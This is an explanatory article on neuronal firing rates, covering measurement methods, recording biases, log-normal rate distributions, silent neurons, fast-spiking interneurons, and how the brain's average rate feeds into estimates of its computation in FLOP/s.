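# Firing rates across neuron types and the average spike rate of the human brain

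## What is a firing rate, and why does the brain's average matter?

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, averaged over a stated time and expressed in hertz (Hz). A spike, or action potential, is the brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its axon, the fibre that carries its output. Firing rates differ more than a hundredfold between neurons. Some neurons produce less than one spike in ten seconds, and a few types can fire 500 times in one second. No instrument can record every neuron in a human brain at once, so the whole-brain average must be estimated from samples and indirect arguments.

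Physiologists want to know the brain's average firing rate because spikes use energy, and the brain's energy supply is limited. The average is also a multiplier in most estimates of how many operations the brain performs per second. AI forecasters have used these estimates to judge how much computing power would match a brain.

### Spikes and synapses

A typical neuron receives signals through its dendrites, which branch off from the cell body, and sends signals out through its axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. At rest, the inside is at about −65 millivolts. If incoming signals raise the voltage to a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps to about +35 millivolts in roughly one millisecond (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas,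 2012, *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*). The whole event lasts about two milliseconds.

The end of the axon splits into branches, which meet other neurons at synapses. When a spike reaches the axon terminal, calcium enters and can trigger the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the narrow gap between the cells. The neurotransmitter binds to the receiving neuron and shifts its voltage. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely.

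Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". One spike in an axon with 5,000 synapses therefore counts as 5,000 spikes through synapses. The count includes every arrival, even though many release no neurotransmitter. The chance of release ranges from below 10% at some synapses to above 90% at others.

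### What a rate depends on

The usual definition is a simple division:

firing rate = number of spikes in a time window ÷ length of the window

A neuron's firing rate depends on the time window used to measure it. If a neuron fires five spikes in the first 100 milliseconds of a ten-second recording and then stays quiet, its rate is 50 Hz over those 100 milliseconds and 0.5 Hz over the full ten seconds. Both figures are correct, but only the long-window rate can be added up across neurons to get the brain's total spike output.

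Some researchers instead invert each interval between consecutive spikes and average the results. For a neuron whose intervals alternate between 10 and 990 milliseconds, this method averages 100 Hz and about 1 Hz to get roughly 50 Hz, although the neuron fires only twice a second. *Statistics of inverse interspike intervals* (2018) confirms that such definitions can give very different averages, and that they agree if one chooses carefully when to read the rate. In the example, a moment picked at random falls in a long interval 99% of the time, so reading the rate at random moments weights each interval by its length and brings the average back to 2 Hz.

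Firing rates also depend on the animal's state. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, estimate that the brain's metabolism, and hence its firing rate, changes by up to twofold between brain states. The firing rates of individual cells can change far more. Some neurons in the cortex and hippocampus are silent while an animal is awake but fire under anaesthesia, so a rate measured under anaesthesia is a poor guide to the same cell's rate in an alert animal.

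The choice of cells to record probably causes the most trouble. In several cortical areas, a small minority of neurons fires most of the spikes. If 90 out of 100 neurons fire at 0.05 Hz and the other ten fire at 10 Hz, the average is about 1 Hz, although the typical neuron fires at 0.05 Hz. An experimenter who finds only the busy cells will report 10 Hz.

### How researchers record spikes

An extracellular electrode is a thin metal wire or silicon probe that the experimenter pushes into the tissue to pick up small voltage changes from spikes in nearby cells. One recording site usually picks up several neurons, so software groups the pulses by shape and assigns each group to a cell. This step, called spike sorting, often needs 10,000 to 40,000 voltage samples per second. Extracellular electrodes record the timing of spikes very precisely, but they can't detect a neuron that doesn't fire.

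Electrodes also pick up far fewer neurons than are within their range. They can detect a cell up to about 50 micrometres away, and *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (2015) puts about a hundred neurons within that distance, of which researchers usually identify fewer than ten. The density that Marblestone and colleagues use for mouse cortex, 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, gives only about 50, but most of those would still be missing. The electrode may have damaged some cells, the body of the probe may block their signals, or they may be silent neurons, which fire so rarely that standard recordings tend to miss them. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (2022) recounts that experimenters used to make the bias toward active neurons worse by advancing a single electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a cell that fired vigorously,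 and then recording that cell.

In **whole-cell patch recording**, the experimenter seals a fine glass pipette onto one neuron and opens the membrane under its tip, so that the pipette measures the voltage inside the cell. The recording captures every spike, and the experimenter can choose the cell without knowing whether it fires. The drawback is that the method covers only one or a few cells at a time.

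**Calcium imaging** detects spikes through the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers give the cells a fluorescent indicator that brightens with calcium and film them through a microscope. The image can include quiet cells as well as active ones, and an average must count both. But the signal is slow. Marblestone and colleagues cite recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons in behaving mice with a resolution of about 100 milliseconds, roughly fifty times the length of a spike. Researchers must also calibrate the signal to convert brightness into a number of spikes.

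Patch recording and calcium imaging, the two less selective methods, often reveal that a large share of neurons are mostly silent, according to *A Detailed Data-Driven Network Model of Prefrontal Cortex* (2016). *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* (2016) reports that about 50% of neurons appear active with optical methods, but under 10% do with electrical ones. How much this should lower an average measured with electrodes depends on why the electrodes miss cells. If the undetected nine-tenths are silent, the true average is about a tenth of the recorded one, but if the electrodes miss cells that fire as often as the rest, the recorded average needs no correction.

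### How many neurons and synapses there are

Calculating an average firing rate for the brain also requires a count of its neurons. The standard estimate is 86 billion, most of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up only a tenth of its mass.

| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of brain mass | Main cell types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% | Granule cells: tiny excitatory neurons, nearly all of the total. Purkinje cells: large inhibitory neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, about 28 million |
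| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 82% | Pyramidal cells: the main excitatory neurons. Inhibitory interneurons, among them fast-spiking cells that can sustain hundreds of hertz |
| Rest of the brain | under 1 billion | 0.8% | 8% | Many types, in the brainstem, thalamus, basal ganglia and elsewhere |

The regional neuron counts come from *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009), and the 0.8% for the rest of the brain comes from *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements. Before 2009, most textbooks gave the total as 100 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel could find no original source for that number. Her group breaks a brain region down into a uniform suspension, counts the cell nuclei in samples of it, and uses a protein marker to identify which nuclei belong to neurons.

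The newer figure is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of only four men, which narrow the average only to between about 73 and 99 billion neurons. A second study used the same method on five older women and found a range of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference.

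A different technique, which samples cells in thin slices under a microscope, produces higher counts. It is also the source of the figure of 28 million Purkinje cells. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report 109 billion granule cells, and 19 billion neurons in the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) for women and 23 billion for men. These counts would put the whole brain at more than 120 billion neurons, so the total is uncertain by about a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in firing rates.

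Purkinje cells are very rare under either method. The brain has about one for every 3,000 neurons, so a high firing rate among them adds little to the average over all neurons.

Synapses are harder to count. They measure 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and they start to decay soon after death. Most estimates that Carlsmith found lie between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, and between 10^14 and 10^15 in the whole brain. The research group AI Impacts favours the lower part of that range, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. For the cortex alone, AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* cites a count of 1.5 × 10^14. A separate estimate of 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each gives a similar total, 1.4 × 10^14.

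### Two kinds of average

The phrase "average firing rate of the brain" can mean two different things. Each neuron i, numbered from 1 to n, has a firing rate rᵢ and sends signals through sᵢ synapses.

per-neuron average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n

synapse-weighted average = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The per-neuron average is all the spikes in the brain per second divided by the number of neurons. In the synapse-weighted average each neuron counts in proportion to its output synapses, so it gives the rate at which spikes arrive at an average synapse. A brain of three neurons shows how far apart the two can be:

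| Neuron | Output synapses | Firing rate | Spikes through synapses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1 Hz | 9,000 |
| B | 900 | 10 Hz | 9,000 |
| C | 100 | 49 Hz | 4,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 60 Hz | 22,900 |

The per-neuron average is 60 ÷ 3 = 20 Hz. The synapse-weighted average is 22,900 ÷ 10,000 = 2.29 Hz, almost nine times lower. Multiplying the 10,000 synapses by 20 Hz would give 200,000 spikes through synapses per second instead of the true 22,900. If A and C swapped rates, so that the best-connected neuron was also the busiest, the per-neuron average would stay at 20 Hz, but the synapse-weighted average would rise to about 45 Hz.

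The general relation is:

synapse-weighted average = per-neuron average + (covariance of s and r ÷ average of s)

The covariance is positive if neurons with many synapses tend to fire faster than average, negative if they tend to fire more slowly, and zero if synapse count and firing rate have no linear relation. The averages agree only when the covariance is zero.

The per-neuron and synapse-weighted averages are likely to differ in the human brain. Granule cells make up about four-fifths of the neurons, so the per-neuron average depends mostly on their rate. If the AI Impacts figures are right, the cortex has less than a fifth of the neurons but between half and four-fifths of the synapses. Those figures count synapses by location, while the weighted average counts them by the neuron that sends the signal, but most synapses in the cortex come from cortical neurons. Cortical rates should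 therefore count for much more in the synapse-weighted average than in the per-neuron one.

### From firing rate to operations per second

The most common way to estimate the brain's computation assigns a fixed number of operations to each spike through a synapse:

operations per second = number of synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike through a synapse

The average must be synapse-weighted, because only that average, multiplied by the number of synapses, gives the true number of spikes arriving at synapses per second. Estimates of the brain's computation often use the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. The simplest estimate counts one FLOP per arriving spike. Carlsmith reasons that a spike through a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount, which a computer can represent with a single addition.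 A synapse that receives no spike adds no FLOPs.

Because the formula is a product, an error in any factor changes the result in proportion. With 2 × 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per spike arrival, an average of 1 Hz gives 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an average of 10 Hz gives 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The rates used in actual estimates differ by more than tenfold. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 Hz, while some of the earlier estimates that Martins and colleagues list assume 7.5 Hz and others assume 200 Hz.

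## How often do pyramidal cells in the cortex fire?

Most pyramidal cells in the cortex fire less than once a second. Pyramidal cells averaged about 0.3 Hz in one set of recordings from sleeping patients, and about 85% of them fired below 1 Hz in the prefrontal cortex of awake mice. Other experiments found averages of several hertz, and some monkey studies found 20 Hz or more. The results vary partly because cortical areas and brain states differ, and partly because recording methods detect cells that fire often more easily than cells that rarely fire.

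### Rates in rodents and monkeys

The effect of the recording method is easiest to see in the mouse prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where one research group recorded in two ways. *GluN2A-NMDA receptor inhibition disinhibits the prefrontal cortex, reduces forced swim immobility* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the group's earlier patch recordings from awake mice, which sampled cells regardless of their activity. About 85% of the presumed pyramidal cells in those recordings fired below 1 Hz. For the 2025 study, the group also implanted tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that detect spikes from outside the cells. The tetrodes picked up 87 neurons with the wide spikes typical of pyramidal cells, and these averaged 2.72 Hz.

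The tetrodes also recorded relatively few quiet cells. Wide-spiking cells that fired below 1 Hz averaged 0.54 Hz, and those above 1 Hz averaged 3.33 Hz. Since the overall average was 2.72 Hz, only about 22% of the cells can have fired below 1 Hz, compared with 85% in the patch recordings. Behaviour may explain part of the gap, because the mice in the patch experiments had their heads fixed above a treadmill, while the tetrode mice moved around their home cages. A bias toward active cells in the tetrode recordings would also widen the gap.

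Pyramidal cells in the hippocampus, an evolutionarily older part of the cortex that is important for memory, also tend to fire slowly. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* reports a median rate of 0.62 Hz while animals explored a maze and 0.51 Hz in the first hours of natural sleep afterwards.

But a method that doesn't favour active cells can still produce a high average. In juxtacellular recording, the experimenter presses a glass pipette against a cell without breaking its membrane, and can find the cell whether or not it fires. O'Connor and colleagues recorded 106 neurons this way in the barrel cortex of mice, which processes signals from the whiskers. From these data, *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* estimates that about 15% of the neurons fire below 0.01 Hz, 25% between 0.01 and 1 Hz, and 25% above 10 Hz, which leaves about 35% between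 1 and 10 Hz.

The review also fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve, to the rates of cells firing above 0.01 Hz. Its mean is the product of its two parameters, 0.38 × 22.3, or about 8.5 Hz. Including the silent cells lowers the average to roughly 7 Hz. The average for pyramidal cells alone is probably lower, because the sample also includes interneurons, which usually fire faster. About 60% of the cells in this sample fired above 1 Hz, compared with 15% of the patched cells in prefrontal cortex. Quiet cells are common in both areas, but a rate from one area can't be assumed to hold for the whole cortex.

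The highest figures come from monkeys. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* (Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell, 2008) compiles firing rates from earlier single-neuron recordings to estimate how much energy perception uses. In area MT, which analyses visual motion, neurons fired at about 8 Hz in darkness and 20 Hz while the monkey watched randomly moving dots. Baseline rates were about 15 Hz in the secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and about 25 Hz in the primary auditory cortex.

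The rise from 8 to 20 Hz suggests that a strong stimulus can more than double the activity of an area. But MT neurons fired at 8 Hz even in the dark, many times faster than most mouse prefrontal cells, and the stimulus does not explain that difference. Experimenters recording with a single electrode tend to find fast-firing cells and often look for neurons that respond to the task. These rates therefore probably overstate the average for all pyramidal cells in each area, though nobody has measured by how much.

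Firing rates also depend on a cell's depth in the cortex, which has six layers. In *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, Barth and Poulet found that the middle and deep layers of primary sensory areas produce the most spikes. Cells in the upper layers fire much less often, and some appear silent. Recording only from the upper layers would therefore tend to underestimate the average for the full thickness of the cortex.

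### Rates in the human cortex

Researchers can usually record single neurons in a living person only when a patient needs electrodes or brain surgery, most often for epilepsy. Peyrache and colleagues (2012), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics of neocortical excitation and inhibition during human sleep*, recorded up to 90 cells at once with a grid of electrodes. They separated presumed pyramidal cells from presumed interneurons by the shape of their spikes. To check the labels, they looked for pairs of cells in which one appeared to excite or inhibit the other directly.

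*Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* (Pelkonen, Pistono and colleagues, 2021) reviews human recordings in which pyramidal cells averaged about 0.3 Hz and interneurons about 2 Hz. Interneurons made up 24% of the cells, so the average over both types was 0.76 × 0.3 + 0.24 × 2, or about 0.7 Hz, and interneurons produced roughly two-thirds of the spikes. Even if 0.3 Hz is right for pyramidal cells, it is less than half the average rate for all the neurons in the sample.

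Peyrache's group recorded from the upper layers of the middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain. Pelkonen and colleagues also review a 2016 study of the same region, which found that pyramidal cells fired at 1.9 to 2.6 Hz, six to nine times the rate Peyrache's group found. Sleep can't easily explain the difference, because the 2016 study found no significant change between sleep and waking. In the wider literature, Pelkonen and colleagues found that average cortical rates were typically 0.1 to 1.4 Hz, although some studies reported 4 to 7 Hz. They attribute most of the variation to how researchers detect and sort spikes.

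*Travelling spindles create necessary conditions for spike-timing-dependent plasticity in humans* allows a rough check using another set of sleep recordings, from 156 pyramidal cells and 39 interneurons in four patients with epilepsy. The study focused on sleep spindles, bursts of rhythmic brain activity that lasted 0.47 seconds on average. During about 8% of spindles, a pyramidal cell on the same electrode fired at least once. If each electrode picked up one pyramidal cell and its spikes fell at random, the firing rate would be −ln(1 − 0.08) ÷ 0.47, or about 0.18 Hz, which is much closer to 0.3 Hz than to 2 Hz. The true rate would be higher if the cells fired in bursts, as pyramidal cells often do, and lower if each electrode picked up several cells.

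Surgeons have recently begun to record with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that can read from 384 sites at once. Silva, Marathe and colleagues (2026), in *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges*, recorded 1,152 neurons in four patients during awake epilepsy surgery. The probes spanned the depth of the cortex, so the sample was not limited to the upper layers. But all the tissue was in the zone that gave rise to seizures, and the team chose sites with frequent abnormal discharges in order to study them. The usable recordings lasted only 9 to 23 minutes. For these reasons, the sample is a poor basis for a normal human average despite its size.

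The choice of recordings can also introduce bias. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* reused Neuropixels data from the prefrontal cortex of two patients, one awake and one under general anaesthesia, and left out a third because the recording contained very few spikes. That was reasonable for a study of electrode spacing, which needs spikes to count, but the same exclusion would make an estimate of the average firing rate too high.

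| Area | Method and state | Cells | Firing rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse prefrontal cortex | Patch recording, awake | Presumed pyramidal | About 85% below 1 Hz | Dong and colleagues |
| Mouse prefrontal cortex | Tetrodes, awake | 87 wide-spiking | Mean 2.72 Hz | Dong and colleagues |
| Mouse barrel cortex | Juxtacellular recording, awake | 106 of all types | About 40% below 1 Hz; mean about 7 Hz, from the fitted curve | *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* |
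| Monkey area MT | Single-neuron recording, darkness | Visual motion neurons | Mean about 8 Hz | Schölvinck and colleagues |
| Monkey area MT | Single-neuron recording, viewing moving dots | Visual motion neurons | Mean about 20 Hz | Schölvinck and colleagues |
| Human temporal cortex | Electrode grid, sleep | Presumed pyramidal | Mean about 0.3 Hz | Pelkonen and colleagues |
| Human temporal cortex, 2016 study | Extracellular electrodes, sleep and waking | Presumed pyramidal | Mean 1.9–2.6 Hz | Pelkonen and colleagues |

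### The log-normal distribution

A few busy cells can dominate an average firing rate. The rates of individual cortical neurons span at least four orders of magnitude, according to *The log-dynamic brain* (Buzsáki and Mizuseki, 2014). In every cortical region that researchers had examined by then, the rates of the main excitatory cells roughly followed a log-normal distribution. The logarithms of such rates form a bell curve, while the rates themselves cluster near zero, with a long tail of fast cells.

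Two numbers describe a log-normal distribution: the median, which half the cells exceed, and σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate. The mean follows from them:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

A lognormal distribution with a median of 0.2 Hz and σ = 1.5 has a mean of 0.2 × exp(1.125), or about 0.62 Hz. The mean is about three times the median because a step up on a logarithmic scale adds more hertz than an equal step down removes. One standard deviation is a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5, so a cell one standard deviation above the median fires at 0.90 Hz and a cell one below fires at 0.045 Hz. Their average is 0.47 Hz, more than twice the median, and cells further out in the upper tail raise the mean further.

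A log-normal distribution with a median of 0.2 Hz and σ = 1.5 has a mean of 0.62 Hz and puts 86% of cells below 1 Hz, close to the 85% that Dong and colleagues report from patch recordings in mouse prefrontal cortex. Other combinations of median and σ would fit that percentage equally well, so the match doesn't establish that the mean is 0.62 Hz. It does show that a mean of about 0.6 Hz is compatible with only one pyramidal cell in seven reaching 1 Hz.

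The mean is very sensitive to σ. With the median still at 0.2 Hz, σ = 1 gives a mean of 0.33 Hz and σ = 2 gives 1.48 Hz. The hippocampal cells in natural sleep had approximately log-normal rates, with a median of 0.51 Hz, and the middle half of the cells spanned 0.79 Hz. Those figures imply a σ of about 1.06 and a mean of about 0.9 Hz.

A small sample can therefore give an average that is too low or too high. If an experimenter patches 20 cells and happens to find none of the rare fast ones, the average will be too low, even though the method has no bias toward particular cells. Adding one cell that fires at 20 Hz would raise the average by almost 1 Hz.

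The same formula gives the share of spikes that the busiest cells produce. Weighting each cell by its rate shifts the bell curve right by σ² on the logarithmic scale. In the example, half of all spikes come from cells that fire faster than 0.2 × exp(2.25), or about 1.9 Hz, which is nearly ten times the median cell's rate. The busiest tenth of cells produce 59% of the spikes, and the slower half produce 7%.

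Measured shares of spikes are similar. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* reports that the slower-firing half of neurons produced 4.1% of the spikes in juxtacellular recordings from mouse barrel cortex and 8.7% in Neuropixels recordings from mouse visual cortex. The gamma curve for the barrel cortex implies that the most active tenth of the non-silent cells produced about half of the spikes.

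The log-normal curve is only an approximation. In the review, the gamma distribution fitted both the juxtacellular and the Neuropixels data better, because real populations contain more very slow cells than a log-normal curve predicts. An earlier comparison of eight datasets was split five to three between the two distributions. The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated total number of spikes, because the slowest cells contribute so few, but it changes the estimated median and the share of cells that count as silent.

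Mixing a few fast interneurons with slow pyramidal cells lengthens the tail of the firing-rate distribution, but the distribution is roughly log-normal even without them. Buzsáki and Mizuseki compared recordings in which researchers had and hadn't separated the two cell types. In a sample of 145 neurons from the auditory cortex of awake rats, removing seven cells with narrow spikes, which were probably interneurons, made the fast end of the distribution similar to that of samples containing only pyramidal cells.

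The skew in firing rates plausibly comes from the way neurons turn input into spikes. Cortical neurons receive excitation and inhibition that nearly cancel, so their voltage usually stays below the spiking threshold and crosses it only during chance fluctuations. In this range, each equal step in average voltage toward the threshold raises the firing rate by more than the step before. If average voltages vary between neurons in a bell curve, firing rates will be strongly skewed. Computer models produce skewed rates this way, and recordings from turtle spinal cords support the mechanism.

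Cells that fire faster than others also tend to keep doing so. Buzsáki and Mizuseki describe recordings in which the same neurons ranked high or low in sleep and waking, and in familiar and new mazes. If the most active cells changed from minute to minute, rates averaged over an hour would be much more equal than rates averaged over one minute. Because the ranking persists, a small minority of cells still produces most of the spikes in longer recordings.

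### How electrodes miss quiet cells

Extracellular recording is biased toward fast-firing cells at several stages, starting with detection. The voltage from a spike is small, about 20 to 100 microvolts, and falls roughly with the square of the distance from the cell. Software usually registers a spike only if its voltage exceeds four to six times the standard deviation of the background noise, so a distant cell can fire often and still go undetected.

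Pelkonen and colleagues treat the 50-micrometre detection range as a minimum, and put the density of human cortex at 44,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A sphere of that radius contains:

(4/3) × π × (0.05 mm)³ × 44,000 per mm³ ≈ 23 neurons

A sphere with a radius of 100 micrometres around the electrode contains about 184 neurons. The number grows with the cube of the radius, so estimates of how many neurons an electrode misses depend heavily on the assumed distance. Five identified cells would be 22% of the neurons within 50 micrometres but only 3% of those within 100.

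In the next stage, spike sorting, a cell that fires only a few times may not produce enough pulses to form a recognisable group. In recordings as short as those of Silva and colleagues, a neuron firing at 0.01 Hz would produce only 5 to 14 spikes, while one firing at 3 Hz would produce thousands. Unassigned spikes go into a mixture called multi-unit activity, which researchers often leave out when they calculate rates for individual neurons.

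Researchers may then apply a minimum-rate filter, which removes the slow cells that survived sorting. Such filters can be useful when the aim is to study how neurons respond to a task. In one set of rat prefrontal recordings that Buzsáki and Mizuseki show, for example, the researchers had excluded neurons whose peak rate in a maze was below 1 Hz. A cutoff on the average rate would have the following effect on a log-normal population with a median of 0.2 Hz and σ = 1.5:

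| Minimum average rate | Cells kept | Spikes kept | Mean rate of the cells kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.62 Hz |
| 0.01 Hz | 98% | Nearly 100% | 0.63 Hz |
| 0.1 Hz | 68% | 98% | 0.89 Hz |
| 1 Hz | 14% | 67% | 2.9 Hz |

A cutoff of 0.1 Hz removes a third of the cells but only 2% of the spikes, so the recorded average rises mainly because there are fewer cells to divide by. A cutoff of 1 Hz raises the average almost fivefold, to 2.9 Hz, close to the 2.72 Hz that Dong and colleagues measured with tetrodes. Their tetrodes did detect some slower cells, so the match suggests only that missing quiet cells can create a difference this large.

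Modern probes have reduced the problem because experimenters insert them without searching for active cells, and because electrodes that stay in place for hours or days have more time to collect spikes from slow neurons. However, *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* cites an anatomical estimate that Neuropixels should have found about twice as many neurons in mouse cortex as they did. It also notes that multi-unit activity typically contains 20% to 50% as many spikes as the identified neurons produce.

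These two figures allow a rough correction. If the missing half of the neurons produced all of the multi-unit activity, there would be 120 to 150 spikes in total for every 100 from the identified cells, spread over twice as many neurons. The true average rate would then be 60% to 75% of the recorded one. Some of the unassigned spikes may come from identified cells or from neurons outside the assumed radius, which would lower the average further, to 50% of the recorded rate if none of the unassigned spikes counted. On this evidence, the bias in Neuropixels recordings is at most about a factor of two, much too small to explain the whole range of published cortical rates.

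### Are most cortical neurons silent?

In 2006, Shoham and colleagues suggested that at least 90% of cortical neurons might be silent, which they called a possible "dark matter" problem. They noted that experimenters identify only a few of the many neurons within an electrode's range. If the electrode can detect every nearby neuron that fires, the others must be silent.

The conclusion depends on that last condition, and electrodes don't meet it. They also miss neurons that fire slowly, have weak signals or produce spikes that the software can't separate. The assumed recording radius matters too, as the calculation for human cortex shows. A ten-to-one mismatch therefore doesn't mean that nine out of ten neurons are silent.

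Recordings that select cells without regard to firing provide a better test. In the juxtacellular data from mouse barrel cortex, 14 of the 106 neurons, or 13%, fired below 0.01 Hz. Given the sample size, the true share is plausibly between about 8% and 21%, but not 90%. The review that reanalysed these data concludes that the dark matter problem is a "non-problem" because most of the undetected neurons fire slowly.

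Patch and juxtacellular recordings also have weaknesses. Buzsáki and Mizuseki point out that patching a neuron may change how it fires, and that the difficulty of holding a cell for long may favour active ones. The barrel cortex sample comes from one area of one species, and the silent share could be larger in quieter areas or in the upper layers. But for the silent share to be 90% rather than 13%, the method would have to miss almost all the silent cells, and nothing about how it finds cells suggests that it does.

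Imaging gives a higher estimate of the share of active neurons. About half appear active with optical methods, according to the comparison of optical and electrical recordings described earlier. However, calcium indicators don't reliably show single spikes, so a neuron that fires one isolated spike a minute can look silent. The inactive half is therefore better read as an upper limit on the silent share in those experiments, and even that limit is far below 90%.

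The share of neurons counted as silent also depends on the cutoff. In the barrel cortex sample, 13% of neurons are silent with a cutoff of 0.01 Hz, and about 40% would be with a cutoff of 1 Hz. The 1 Hz cutoff would also include 85% of the presumed pyramidal cells that Dong and colleagues patched in prefrontal cortex. Much of the disagreement disappears once the cutoff is explicit, because a neuron firing at 0.5 Hz is silent by the 1 Hz cutoff but still fires 1,800 times an hour.

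Saak Ovsepian made the stronger claim in 2019 that the great majority of neurons in an intact brain never fire. Ovsepian argues that these cells belong to ancient circuits the brain no longer uses, that inhibition keeps them quiet, and that natural selection doesn't remove them because they don't affect behaviour. The evidence includes recordings from the auditory cortex of rats, in which fewer than 10% of neurons responded to sounds, and imaging studies that found similarly small responses in areas for smell, taste, vision and touch.

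The low share of responding cells is evidence that each sound activates few neurons, but neurons that don't respond to a sound may still fire at other times. In the same auditory recordings, most neurons had low firing rates, and the rates followed an approximately log-normal distribution.

The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Silent Neurons*, objects that the experiments tested only a narrow range of stimuli. If each neuron responds to only a few things, most will be quiet during any one test, and some will stay quiet throughout the experiment because it never presents a stimulus they respond to. Ovsepian considered this explanation but thought nobody had shown that it could account for so many inactive cells. Neuroskeptic replies that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that a neuron never fires, since no experiment has exposed a rat to every sound it could hear.

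Short recordings also make it hard to tell a silent neuron from one that rarely fires. If spikes occur at random with an average rate r, the chance of seeing none in T seconds is exp(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A neuron that stays silent for ten minutes could therefore still have an average rate of 0.005 Hz (3 ÷ 600), or about 430 spikes a day. If its spikes come in bursts with long gaps between them, ten minutes of silence is even weaker evidence of a low rate.

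A neuron that fires 430 times a day has almost the same effect on the average firing rate as one that never fires. Each adds little or nothing to the spike total but still counts as one neuron when the total is divided by the number of neurons. We can't infer from this whether either neuron contributes to the brain's computation.

The claim that quiet cells are permanently out of use is harder to reconcile with experiments that change their activity. Buzsáki and Mizuseki describe studies in which strengthening or weakening synapses created new place cells in the hippocampus (neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location) and made others disappear. The effect was strongest in slow-firing cells. In the prefrontal cortex of mice, Dong and colleagues found that switching off one type of inhibitory interneuron significantly raised the firing rate of pyramidal cells. Inhibition holds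 these cells back, as Ovsepian's account requires, but they can fire more within the same experiment when inhibition weakens.

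## Which neurons fire at tens of hertz, and what lets them?

Purkinje cells, neurons in the cerebellar nuclei and output neurons of the basal ganglia fire at tens of hertz even when an animal is still. Fast-spiking interneurons in the cortex can reach several hundred hertz, but interneurons recorded in patients average only about 2 to 8 Hz, so a neuron's maximum rate is a poor guide to its ordinary rate. The two rates also depend partly on different ion channels. Kv3 potassium channels allow very fast firing, while a small, persistent sodium current seems to keep Purkinje cells firing without input.

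### Fast-spiking interneurons

Fast-spiking interneurons make up a third to 40% of the inhibitory interneurons in the cortex. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016) reports patch-clamp recordings from 92 of them in slices of brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients. To find each neuron's maximum rate, the team injected a steady current for half a second at a time and raised it in steps until the spikes became smaller than 30 millivolts.

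The cells' maximum firing rate over half a second averaged 338 Hz, or about 169 spikes, and ranged from 191 to 641 Hz. The instantaneous maximum, calculated from the shortest interval between two spikes, was 453 Hz.

The maximum also varied between species and between areas of the cortex:

| Tissue | Cells | Maximum over half a second | Instantaneous maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, mostly temporal cortex | 92 | 338 Hz | 453 Hz |
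| Monkey, frontal and temporal cortex | 23 | 450 Hz | 611 Hz |
| Mouse, entorhinal cortex | 41 | 215 Hz | 342 Hz |
| Mouse, primary visual cortex | 45 | 415 Hz | 582 Hz |

Illness may have affected the human result, since 22 of the 24 patients had epilepsy. Cells from the other two patients had a slightly higher average maximum rate (360 Hz versus 335 Hz). The difference was not statistically significant, but 13 cells from two people are too few to rule out an effect.

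Fast-spiking cells also produce very short intervals in living animals. Wang and colleagues recorded 18 neurons with narrow spikes, probably fast-spiking interneurons, in the parietal cortex of a monkey looking at a fixed point. The neurons' maximum instantaneous rates averaged 746 Hz. One cell reached 1,717 Hz, which would mean two spikes 0.58 milliseconds apart. That leaves a neuron almost no time to recover, so the spike-sorting software may have assigned spikes from two neurons to one.

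A few very short intervals between spikes are weak evidence of a neuron's average rate. In the monkey, only about 5% of intervals corresponded to rates above 363 Hz.

Ordinary rates in people are far below the maximum. In the recordings from sleeping patients described earlier, interneurons averaged about 2 Hz. Pelkonen and colleagues also cite the 2016 study of the same brain region, which found 6.4 to 8.1 Hz. The maximum in human slices is about 40 to 170 times these averages, but both averages include slower types of interneuron, so fast-spiking cells alone may fire more often.

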